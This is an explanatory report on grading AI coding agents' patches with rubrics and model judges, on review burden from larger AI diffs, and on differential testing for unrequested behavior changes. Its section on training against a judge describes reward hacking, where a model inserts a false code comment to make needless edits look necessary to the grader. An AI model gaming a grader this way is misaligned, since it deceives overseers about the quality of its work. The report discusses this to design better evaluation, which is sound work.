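- **Spec alignment:** The patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** The patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things on a large scale, or make unneeded changes to the project's dependencies.
- **Runtime:** The changed code should behave as intended when it runs.

Two of these areas cover unrequested changes. The prompt for the file-change criteria tells the agent to "penalize unrelated file churn", meaning edits to files that have nothing to do with the task.

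Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A second model, the judge, reads the issue and the diff and marks each criterion as 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

```
score = sum(weight * mark) / sum(weight)
```

Here is an original rubric in this format for the request "Fix `pair_sums` so that `pair_sums([1, 2, 3]) == [3, 5]`". The first criterion covers the requested fix, and the others cover unrequested changes.

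| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds every neighboring pair in a list of numbers of any length | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still raises an error on missing values | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still returns whole numbers when given whole numbers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves names, comments and other functions alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.50** | **0.63** |

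Patch B loses points for how its conversion line handles missing values and number types. But the no-op scores higher than Patch B because it changes nothing, so it can't violate any of the criteria about unrequested changes. A simple remedy is to give 0 to any patch that fails the first criterion.

A system can use the score in three ways:

- **As a label:** A cutoff divides patches into acceptable and unacceptable. With a cutoff of 0.7, Patch A passes and Patch B doesn't. Such labels could also supply preference pairs.
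- **To choose among patches:** The system generates several patches and keeps the one with the highest score.
- **As a reward:** Reinforcement learning uses the score in place of a reward based on edit size.

Scoring no-ops 0 matters most when the score is used as a training reward. Suppose a model's four attempts are Patch A, Patch B and two no-ops. With the original scores, the average is 0.69, and training discourages Patch B more than it discourages the no-ops. If the no-ops score 0, the average falls to 0.375, and training reinforces Patch A strongly and Patch B slightly while discouraging the no-ops.

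### Do rubrics select better patches?

Raghavendra and colleagues tested rubrics for choosing among patches. Two Qwen models each wrote 16 patches for every issue in SWE-bench Verified, and several methods each picked one of the 16. The table shows the percentage of issues whose chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
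| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| A model's direct verdict on each patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Rubrics gave the best results for both models, 3.5 and 4.0 points ahead of the next-best method. This experiment measured only whether the chosen patches passed the tests, so it doesn't show whether they contained fewer unneeded changes.

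*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version on 7,291 patches from 15 systems. When a passing and a failing patch for the same issue were compared, the passing patch scored higher 82.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

They also repeated the comparison with one area of the rubric at a time. The passing patch scored higher 76% to 77% of the time on file change, spec alignment and runtime, but only 58% of the time on integrity. Integrity separates the patches less well because a patch can leave everything else intact without fixing the bug, as the no-op for `pair_sums` does.

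Integrity criteria could still be good at identifying unrequested changes, because tests are a poor standard for judging scope. Patches A and B pass the same test, so always preferring Patch A would not raise a grader's score in this comparison. A better experiment would compare rubric scores with programmers' choices between working patches, such as those Zhu and colleagues collected.

Some results suggest that the scores do respond to extra edits. In Raghavendra and colleagues' study, patches that passed the tests scored close to the maximum on spec alignment and integrity, but still lost points for edits that went too far. In one of Gerek and colleagues' cases, entering too large a year caused a crash, and thirteen systems fixed it by catching the error in the same place. The nine that edited only the relevant file scored 1.0, and the four that also edited other files scored 0.909. Whether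 those four deserved the deduction depends on what they added, since a maintainer might welcome an extra test.

Agreement between model judges and people is also weaker evidence about scope, because it was measured on verdicts about whole patches. Shi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, with rubrics that developers had checked and corrected. On 115 patches, its verdicts had a kappa of 0.57 with the human consensus. It accepted 93% of the patches that the raters had judged valid, but they had rejected about a third of the patches it accepted. Kappa was 0.75 on the patches where all three raters had agreed from the start.

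### Valid fixes that lose points

A scope criterion must specify where a patch may make changes, and it can easily be too narrow. Suppose the rubric for `pair_sums` required the patch to replace the 2 with a 1 on the `return` line. The two-line fix that first stores `len(xs) - 1` in a variable would fail that criterion, even though it is correct and changes nothing unrelated.

Gerek and colleagues found signs of this problem when they graded the developers' own patches, which on average scored lowest on file change (0.750) and highest on integrity (0.883). Raghavendra and colleagues also found that file-change criteria could be stricter about where edits were made than the developers' patches were.

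Gerek and colleagues then split the AI patches that passed the tests by how similar their code was to the developers'. Similar patches scored 0.872 on average and different ones 0.777. The gap was widest on file change, where the averages were 0.793 and 0.680. Some of the different patches may have contained unnecessary changes, so overly narrow criteria may not explain the whole gap.

The agent that wrote these rubrics had no access to the developers' patches. It was given only the number of lines each patch changed, which roughly determined how many criteria it wrote. A rubric can therefore be too narrow even when it isn't based on a reference patch, although the model might have memorized some of these public fixes during training.

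A rubric can contradict itself. Raghavendra and colleagues give an example from an issue about saving figures in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. One criterion required a change to the file `figure.py`, while another allowed a fix in either of two places. The model's patch passed all the tests, but it made the fix in the place outside `figure.py`, so it could satisfy only the second criterion.

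Rubrics still need checking even when the rubric writer has seen the developer's fix. Shi and colleagues provided the fix, and developers still had to revise 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. Part of their job was to remove requirements that only the original fix would meet.

Tests can be too narrow for the same reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the tests in a pull request can be overly strict because their authors wrote them to check one specific change. In the case of the year that was too large, all 15 systems failed because the tests required the exact text that the developers' patch returned, and the issue never mentioned that text. The rubric gave full marks to a reasonable alternative.

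To avoid narrow criteria, Gerek and colleagues instruct the agent to accept any reasonable location for a change unless the issue specifies one. They also give criteria about tests and documentation the lowest weight. The remaining gap between similar and different patches suggests that some criteria are still too narrow.

### What did the request imply?

A grader also has to decide which unstated changes a request includes. The `pair_sums` rubric assumes the owner wants missing values to cause an error. Another rubric writer might assume a robust function should skip them and return floating-point numbers. Reversing those two criteria would give Patch B a score of 1.00 and Patch A a score of 0.50.

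The choice of criteria affects real scores as well. Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 issues, using the same model and prompt. A patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. A small difference in score is therefore weak evidence that one patch follows the request more closely than another, especially if the patches were graded with different rubrics.

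Reading the project can help a model find an implied limit that the tests miss. For example, an issue in Django, a web framework, was that a Django model's default sorting fields affected how a query grouped its results. One patch also stopped explicitly requested sorting fields from affecting the grouping. It passed the tests, but the judge marked the rubric's criterion for this behavior as unmet.

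The patch scored 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the developers' fix. Most of that gap came from other criteria. Some required the developers' particular method, and the judge wrongly marked others as unmet. The patch deserved to lose some points, but far fewer than it did.

### Do judges prefer more elaborate code?

Without a rubric, model judges are poor at predicting which of two edits a developer will prefer. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 judges against developers' actual choices, counting only pairs for which a judge gave the same answer with the edits in either order. Even then, the best judge agreed with the developers 56.1% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 53.4%. Many judges often changed their answer when the order changed. Grading each patch separately, as the rubric systems do, avoids that problem.

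In the earlier example, a developer chose the edit with less error handling, while the model judge chose the one with more. That preference would favor Patch B, but one example can't show that judges generally have it. The judges' preference for longer answers is clearer in chat, where they favored longer explanations of code than developers did.

Other studies have found that superficial changes to code can affect a judge's verdict on correctness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges in five programming languages and found that they were more likely to call code correct when it had longer variable names, even though the names didn't affect what the code did. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues in which redundant code also swayed judges.

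These results matter for over-editing because a needless rename or an extra line could make a patch look better to a judge. But the studies are about correctness, and a judge with an explicit criterion against renaming might behave differently. Researchers could test this directly by giving judges pairs like Patches A and B, with and without criteria about scope.

A rubric doesn't make a model judge reliable at reading code. In a case from Gerek and colleagues, a patch made the requested change to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, but also inserted a malformed line into an unrelated method. That line prevented the code from loading, but the judge still gave the patch 0.943. In another case, four patches made the same effective change and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

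### Training a model against a judge

A model trained to satisfy a judge might learn to make extra edits look necessary. For example, it could put this comment above Patch B's conversion line:

```
# Required: missing values would otherwise corrupt the sums
```

The comment is false because the original function stops with an error on missing values. A judge given only the request and the diff might still accept it.

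None of the studies discussed here trained a repair model with a scope rubric as the reward, so there is no direct evidence about whether this happens or whether such training reduces over-editing. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training to future work and list reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, as one of the challenges. When choosing among patches, they showed the judge only the final patch, because earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning could unduly influence a verifier. The judge could still see any justification written in a code comment.

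Removing comments before grading would stop a model from using them to sway the judge, though it could still use persuasive names. Excess edit distance avoids this problem because it counts Patch B's extra tokens whatever the reason for them. Training could therefore use a rubric to decide which changes the request allows and track edit distance separately. If rubric scores rose while fixes for simple bugs grew larger, the model might be learning to sway the judge.

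## Does a smaller diff make AI-written code easier to review?

Reviewers usually respond faster to small diffs, and programmers say they prefer them. Reviewers may also catch more defects in small diffs, but this is less certain because most of the evidence compares changes that differ in more than size. Removing unrequested edits gives reviewers less to read, but it can offset only a small part of the extra work that AI tools create for them.

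Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a reviewer might like the short diff in the wrong patch for `pair_sums`, approve it within a minute and miss that its loop always runs twice.

### The 200-line guideline

The common guideline to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time comes from a study at Cisco Systems. According to CMCrossroads' *code review* page, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months, ending in May 2006. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines.

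CMCrossroads' *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews* mainly measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found for a given amount of code. Density fell as changes grew, and the study concludes that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advises reading fewer than 500 lines an hour.

Smart Bear, which ran the study, had a commercial interest in this kind of review. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers used the company's own tool, Code Collaborator.

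The reviews covered ordinary production code, so nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Defect density could fall in large changes because reviewers miss more, or because those changes contain more repetitive code with fewer defects per line.

Even if the limits are right, they are of little use for judging over-editing in a single function. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair of a one-line bug is far below 200 lines, and at 500 lines an hour it would take about seven minutes to read. That is not long for one patch, but the time adds up for someone who reviews many.

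### Small changes at Google

Google's guide for its engineers also recommends small changes. *Small CLs*, Advinans' copy of the guide, recommends one self-contained change at a time and allows reviewers to reject a change solely because it is too large. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too many, but the reviewer decides.

*Modern Code Review*, Google's 2018 case study of its own code reviews, drew on 12 interviews, a survey of 44 people and the records of 9 million changes. The median change was 24 lines, and more than a tenth of changes modified a single line, according to *Notes on Paper "Modern Code Review"* (2019). Even very large changes had fewer than two reviewers on average, so a larger diff mostly meant more reading for the same person.

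The case study gives the clearest figures on speed. In a passage quoted in Graphite's *Critique and Gerrit*, the median wait for a first response was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. That wait includes the time before a reviewer starts reading, and reviewers may start on small changes sooner because they fit between other tasks. The figures don't show how many defects the reviewers missed.

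### Experiments that split a change in two

An experiment can separate the effect of a diff's size from the effect of its content. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed a change to a small Java game. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files. It combined a refactoring with new behavior for one of the game's enemies, and the researchers had planted three defects in it.

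Half the participants reviewed the code in one pull request, and the other half reviewed the same code in two, with the refactoring separate from the new behavior.

| Result | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

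Splitting the change did not help people find more defects or finish significantly sooner. It did reduce false alarms (reports of problems that weren't there), but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from seven comments and the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

The two groups' answers also differed on whether the change separated its concerns logically and whether it covered too many features. They did not differ significantly on whether the change was comprehensible. A reviewer can therefore notice that a diff is better organized without understanding it better or finding more of its defects.

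With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Other research is more favorable to small changes. Di Biase and colleagues cite a study by Tao and Kim in which separating unrelated changes helped students do better on review tasks in about the same time. They also cite Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones.

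Reviewers may be more likely to object to the clutter in an over-edit than to notice that it changes the program's behavior. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. About 75% concerned how easy the code was to understand or modify and did not affect what the software visibly did. But the study counted only defects that reviewers found, so it doesn't show what share of each kind they missed.

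### Size and trust in AI-written patches

The programmers who compared patches for Zhu and colleagues usually found the smaller one easier to review. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI pull requests. For AI pull requests, respondents gave more weight to whether the change was limited in size and whether the person prompting the AI had expertise, and less to the author's track record.

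They also wanted more evidence. About 65% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less than human ones. If they still had doubts about a change, 43.9% would block it if it was AI code, compared with 19.4% for human code. These answers are self-reported, and busy reviewers may act differently.

### More code than one company could review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

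| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Monthly lines changed per developer | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

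Pull requests also became longer without touching more files. He et al. note that AI tools may write more verbose code. Over-editing or larger features would produce the same pattern, and the data aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

The lighter review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. After the researchers adjusted for developers' usual activity, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

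Reversals reveal a fault only when somebody notices it and decides to undo the change. If Patch B's conversion line silently dropped missing values from a report, months might pass before anyone noticed. He and colleagues therefore rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not slower damage.

The study's design supports its findings about output better than its findings about review. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate, a 46% increase, is smaller than the raw doubling because it excludes changes that affected the whole company. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so even this estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial.

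The review figures are trends across one company, with no comparison group. Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically. Nobody varied the size of the diffs, so the study can't show whether smaller ones would have preserved more human review.

Size isn't the only thing that slows reviewers down. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision. They received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may look harder at AI code, as Rahman and colleagues' survey suggests, or the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways that line counts don't measure.

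### Do people read agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any human participation.

Someone may have read the code even if no review was recorded. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that pull requests from some agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, appear under the name of whoever started the agent. That person could read the diff and merge it without leaving a comment.

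The projects also explain much of the difference. In projects where both agents and people submitted pull requests, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's.

The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and review habits may have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human pull requests.

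Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and others that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. They also show that agents' pull requests receive either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

None of these records shows how closely anyone read the code. An experiment by Singh and others, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, comes closer to showing this. In it, 385 developers accepted or rejected proposed code revisions, some of which were incorrect. Labeling a revision as AI-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

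That matters for over-editing because unneeded checks and branches make code more complex. However, the experiment did not compare revisions with and without unneeded edits, so it doesn't show that such edits cause the same mistakes.

### Why comparing large and small changes can mislead

Maintainers merge larger pull requests from AI agents less often than smaller ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and others that found this for every agent they studied. This correlation does not by itself show that shortening a pull request makes it more acceptable.

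Large changes differ from small ones in purpose as well as size. A five-line pull request might correct a typo, while a 500-line one might add a feature that the maintainers never agreed to. The maintainers would probably prefer the typo correction even if both were the same length.

A large diff can also be a sign that an agent didn't understand the bug. The agent may have kept editing until the tests passed, leaving a patch that is both long and wrong. Removing the unneeded lines would shorten the patch but wouldn't correct the fix.

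Diff size seems to be a poor predictor of how much review a pull request gets. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tried to predict outcomes from what was known when a pull request was opened, including simple measures of its diff. This information explained only a modest part of the differences in comment counts and time to merge. The paper suggests that reviewers' availability and each team's way of working have a large effect.

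The choice of pull requests can also distort the comparison. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 pull requests and excluded 1,249 that had no human comments. This exclusion makes sense for a study of human decisions, but it also removes patches that a maintainer read and approved without commenting, and small, obvious fixes are probably common among those.

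*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies which merged agent pull requests soon need a fix. It compares pull requests within the same project and adjusts for the number of files changed. This accounts for differences between projects but only partly for differences between tasks, because two pull requests that each change three files can still do very different work.

To test this directly, researchers could plant a defect in a fix, show the fix with and without unrequested edits, and measure how long reviewers take and how often they find the defect. None of the studies discussed here did this.

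### Splitting a change or removing part of it

Splitting a large change into many small ones leaves the total amount of code the same. It can also make the code harder to judge, because a reviewer may not see how the pieces interact.

Suppose an agent submits Patch B as two pull requests, one to correct the range and one to add the conversion line. In the second diff, dropping missing values looks like ordinary data cleaning. A reviewer has to read it alongside the code that adds neighbors to notice that the function can now add numbers that weren't next to each other. In a function this short, the reviewer would probably see both lines, but in a real project they could be in different files.

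SwitchDin's *Small PRs*, an adapted version of Google's guide, warns against making a pull request so small that its implications are hard to understand. For instance, a new function that other programs will call should come with an example of its use.

Splitting the change would still let the owner of `pair_sums` accept the corrected range and reject the conversion. Separating different kinds of work can also make each part easier to check. The review guide for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, recommends separating refactoring from behavior changes so that reviewers can check the refactoring more quickly.

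The objection about the total doesn't apply to removing unrequested edits. If nobody wanted the conversion line, leaving it out means nobody has to review it in any pull request. The experiment by di Biase and colleagues doesn't test this benefit, because both groups had the same code to read.

Some unrequested additions do help the reviewer. Tests made up most of the extra edits in Goel and colleagues' study, and they caught many planted bugs. Without them, the diff would be shorter, but the reviewer might have to work out more by hand. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.2% of respondents said reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI pull request, compared with 28.5% for a human one. Respondents also relied less on test coverage for AI code than for human code, so the agent's tests may save these reviewers less work than expected.

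### Can automated reviewers make up the difference?

AI reviewers can cover far more pull requests than people. At the company He et al. studied, AI reviewers were covering more pull requests than human reviewers within months. But pull requests that received written human comments remained slower than before the surge in output. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times improved because more pull requests were merged without written human comments.

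Comments from an AI reviewer can also create more work. Someone has to decide whether each comment is right, and an agent that acts on all of them may add more code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a fully automated test in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third responded to the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the average score on a set of Python tasks did not change significantly. Imbue measured whether the code worked, so the result doesn't show whether the edits grew or shrank.

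An AI reviewer, like a model grading with a rubric, often can't determine whether the owner would welcome an extra change.

### How much can human review still catch?

Smaller diffs would free some of a reviewer's time, but probably not enough to restore the level of review that He and colleagues saw before AI tools spread. If reading time depended only on the number of lines, and each reviewer had twice as many to read as before, removing a fifth of the lines from every pull request would reduce the load to 1.6 times the old level, and returning to the old level would require removing half of them.

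AI-written patches may not contain much excess code to remove. Outside test files, the typical agent's patches in Goel and colleagues' study were only slightly longer than the developers'. Most of the added reading at the company came from the larger number of pull requests, which training models to make minimal edits would not reduce.

The time saved also helps only if reviewers spend it reading the code. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it will miss a fault whether the diff is two lines or 60. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

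Diff size is an unreliable basis for that decision, although it is easy to measure. A rule that automatically approved one-line changes with passing tests would accept the patch that makes `pair_sums` always loop twice.

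## How can unrequested changes in behavior be detected?

No method finds every unrequested change in behavior. Running the old and new code on the same inputs reveals many changes that a project's tests miss, but someone still has to decide which of them the request called for. In the most detailed study of such differences, researchers judged about three in ten of the patches they inspected to be clearly wrong and couldn't reach a verdict on most of the others.

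### What a passing test leaves unchecked

The only test for `pair_sums` uses the input `[1, 2, 3]`. Other inputs show how much it leaves unchecked:

| Input | Original function | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` | `[3]` | `[3, 5]` | `[3.0, 5.0]` |
| `[]` | `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[1, None, 3]` | error | error | `[4.0]` |
| `["a", "b", "c"]` | `["ab"]` | `["ab", "bc"]` | error |
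| `[1, 2, None]` | `[3]` | error | `[3.0]` |

Both patches pass the test. But given `[1, None, 3]`, Patch B returns a number, while the other versions stop with an error. Patch B also can no longer join strings.

Patch A also changes the result for `[1, 2, None]`, which nobody mentioned. The original function stops before it reaches the missing value and returns `[3]`, while Patch A reads the whole list and raises an error. This error follows from the correct fix, but an automatic comparison would report it alongside Patch B's unrequested changes.

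The tests that agents write also concentrate on the requested change. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in agents' patches, the agents' own tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in code the task needed, but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code.

Benchmarks can have the same weakness. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited two code-editing benchmarks, *Can It Edit?* and EDIT-Bench. *Can It Edit?* has a median of 13 tests per problem, which run nearly every line of code, while EDIT-Bench has a median of four, which typically run only 40%.

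The auditors could measure test coverage for 91 EDIT-Bench problems. In 39 of these, the tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. Of those 39 test suites, 59% (about a quarter of the 91) would not detect changes outside the requested region. This figure is approximate because a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did most of the labeling.

One EDIT-Bench problem asks the model to add dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The problem's tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add the right number, change the size of the network's filters without being asked, and still pass.

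High coverage alone doesn't ensure that tests will catch unrequested changes in behavior. For example, the test for `pair_sums` runs every line of Patch B but doesn't check what the conversion does to missing values.

### Existing regression tests

Most projects already have regression tests, which check that an edit hasn't broken behavior that used to work. SWE-bench divides its tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so if an agent's patch makes one fail, the agent has probably broken something.

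These tests take little effort to use, and their failures are fairly easy to interpret. But they cover only what somebody thought to test. A regression test that gives `pair_sums` an empty list, for example, would pass with either patch.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed along with their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the remaining tests on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed. One of the failing patches changed how Django encoded session data, apparently in a way that its existing decoder couldn't read.

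Newer agents also break existing tests. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for computing with arrays of numbers, reports the share of patches that broke at least one:

| Agent | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 27.1% |
| Claude 4.7 | 16.1% |
| Codex 5.3 | 28.1% |
| Codex 5.4 | 36.7% |
| Codex 5.5 | 23.6% |

Each Codex version solved more tasks than the one before, but version 5.4 broke existing tests more often than version 5.3. A model can therefore get better at making requested changes without getting better at preserving the code's other behavior.

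The risk of breaking existing behavior accumulates as an agent keeps working on the same project. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one, and ran hidden tests at every step. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent at some point broke a test that had passed. If the breakages were spread evenly, the chance of one would be roughly 1% to 3% per request.

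The requests did not require these breakages, because the developers' own changes passed the hidden tests at every step. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. Telling an agent when a request had failed verification, and allowing one repair each time, raised the share of sequences completed from 51% to 59%. But it also raised the share of sequences with a broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points, so repairs can cause regressions too.

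Running every test can take a long time, so an agent may run only some of them. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* found that the tests selected by one agent, Agentless, were relevant only 45% of the time, and those selected by another, MASAI, only 4% of the time.

*TDAD* (2026) gives the agent a map of which tests a change might affect. In one experiment, agents with the map submitted an empty patch on 26% of tasks, up from 14%, while the share of tasks solved fell from 31% to 29%. The paper interprets the empty patches as caution when the map indicated a high risk.

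*TDAD* also reports that no patch both solved its task and caused a regression. This is true by definition if a task counts as solved only when the existing tests still pass, as on SWE-bench. The result doesn't show whether patches made changes that the tests can't detect. A training reward that includes old tests, like the one Zhong and colleagues used, also misses these changes.

### Running old and new code on the same inputs

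Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where they behave differently. Nobody has to write down the expected outputs, because the old version supplies them.

Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, count three kinds of difference:

- Only one version raises an error.
- Both versions raise errors, but of different types.
- Both versions finish, but with different outputs.

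By this definition, `[1, None, 3]` exposes Patch B because only the original raises an error.

Which changes are detected also depends on how outputs are compared. On `[1, 2, None]`, the original returns `[3]` and Patch B returns `[3.0]`. Python's equality check treats these as equal, but comparing the printed text would show a difference. Comparing only returned values would also miss changes to files, as in the contract drift case where GPT-5.5 changed how a function saved its measurements.

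Finding an input that reaches the changed code is often the hardest part. A changed function may be private, meaning that users of the project aren't supposed to call it directly. DiffTestGen traces the calls backward to find a public function that leads to it, then prompts a language model to write tests that start there. After running the tests, it gives the model a list of the changed lines they haven't reached. It repeats this process until the tests reach every changed line or stop making progress.

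DiffTestGen found a difference in behavior in 78.2% of 463 pull requests to Python projects. Some of the other 21.8% may not change behavior, so there may have been no difference to find. The tool handles only pull requests that change at most three source files, which would exclude some of the largest agent patches. An earlier tool, *Mokav* (2024), gives the model detailed records of how both versions ran, to help it find an input on which they behave differently.

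### Testing refactorings with thousands of inputs

Differential testing is simplest to apply to refactoring because the new code should behave exactly like the old code. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify Python code or make it faster. If a model couldn't do this safely, it was supposed to return the code unchanged.

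The researchers used fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied inputs. They ran each pair of versions on 1,000 inputs for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions. They counted a refactoring as not equivalent if even one input produced a mismatch.

| Code collection | Refactorings tested | Not equivalent | Not equivalent but passed existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,507 | 333 | 69 |
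| MBPP | 766 | 194 | 42 |
| APPS | 1,265 | 406 | 91 |
| Total | 3,538 | 933 | 202 |

The share of refactorings that changed behavior ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or about 22%. More tests help little if they all check similar cases. The APPS tests missed a slightly larger share than the MBPP tests, even though APPS averages 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three.

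These models are much weaker than current ones, so the rates probably don't apply to today's agents. The programs were also short exercises, and the researchers found more failures on the longer ones.

Fuzzing also needs a rule for which inputs are valid. If the rule for `pair_sums` allows only lists of whole numbers, the fuzzer will never try `None`. If it allows any Python object, the fuzzer may report differences on inputs no caller would use. Dristi and Dwyer reused rules that GPT-4 had proposed and people had checked. *DIFUZZI* (2026) automates more of this process because earlier studies required substantial manual setup.

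### Stating a rule or recording current behavior

Property-based testing also generates many inputs, but checks the new code against a general rule rather than against the old code. For `pair_sums`, the rule could be that a list of *n* ≥ 1 items gives *n* − 1 sums. Patch A follows this rule on lists of numbers, but the wrong patch, which always loops twice, breaks it on a list of four.

Patch B follows the rule on numbers but breaks it on `[1, None, 3]`, because it returns one sum instead of two. The test would expose this only if the generator included missing values and the rule specified how to handle them. Another useful rule is that whole numbers should give whole-number sums. Someone has to think of these rules, but a test can then check each one on thousands of inputs.

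A characterization test records what the code does now, whether or not that behavior is correct. Before editing `pair_sums`, a programmer could write a test recording that `[1, None, 3]` raises an error. Patch B would then fail that test. Characterization tests are easy to generate and especially useful for old code without documentation.

Tests that record existing output also preserve bugs. A test that recorded `[3]` as the output for `[1, 2, 3]` would fail after the correct fix, and so would one that recorded `[3]` for `[1, 2, None]`. Someone has to decide which recorded results to update. If the agent that made the edit also updates the tests, it can record the result of an unrequested change as the expected output.

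### Filtering out formatting and renames

A syntax-aware diff compares the structure of two programs instead of their lines of text. It first turns each version into a syntax tree, which represents the program's statements and how they fit together. The tree leaves out comments, as well as spacing and line breaks that don't affect the program. The tool can also recognize when a variable has only been renamed.

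A tool can filter out many of the edits in a diff that don't affect behavior and leave those that might. This takes little compute because the tool doesn't have to run the code.

A diff that ignores whitespace can miss a change in behavior. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a loop, so indenting a line can change what the program does.

Renaming can also change behavior. Changing `i` to `j` inside `pair_sums` is harmless if the model changes every use. But if the model renames the parameter `xs` to `values`, a call such as `pair_sums(xs=[1, 2, 3])` will fail. A syntax-aware diff can identify the rename, but a tool also has to check whether other code depends on the old name.

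### Why equivalence proofs have limits

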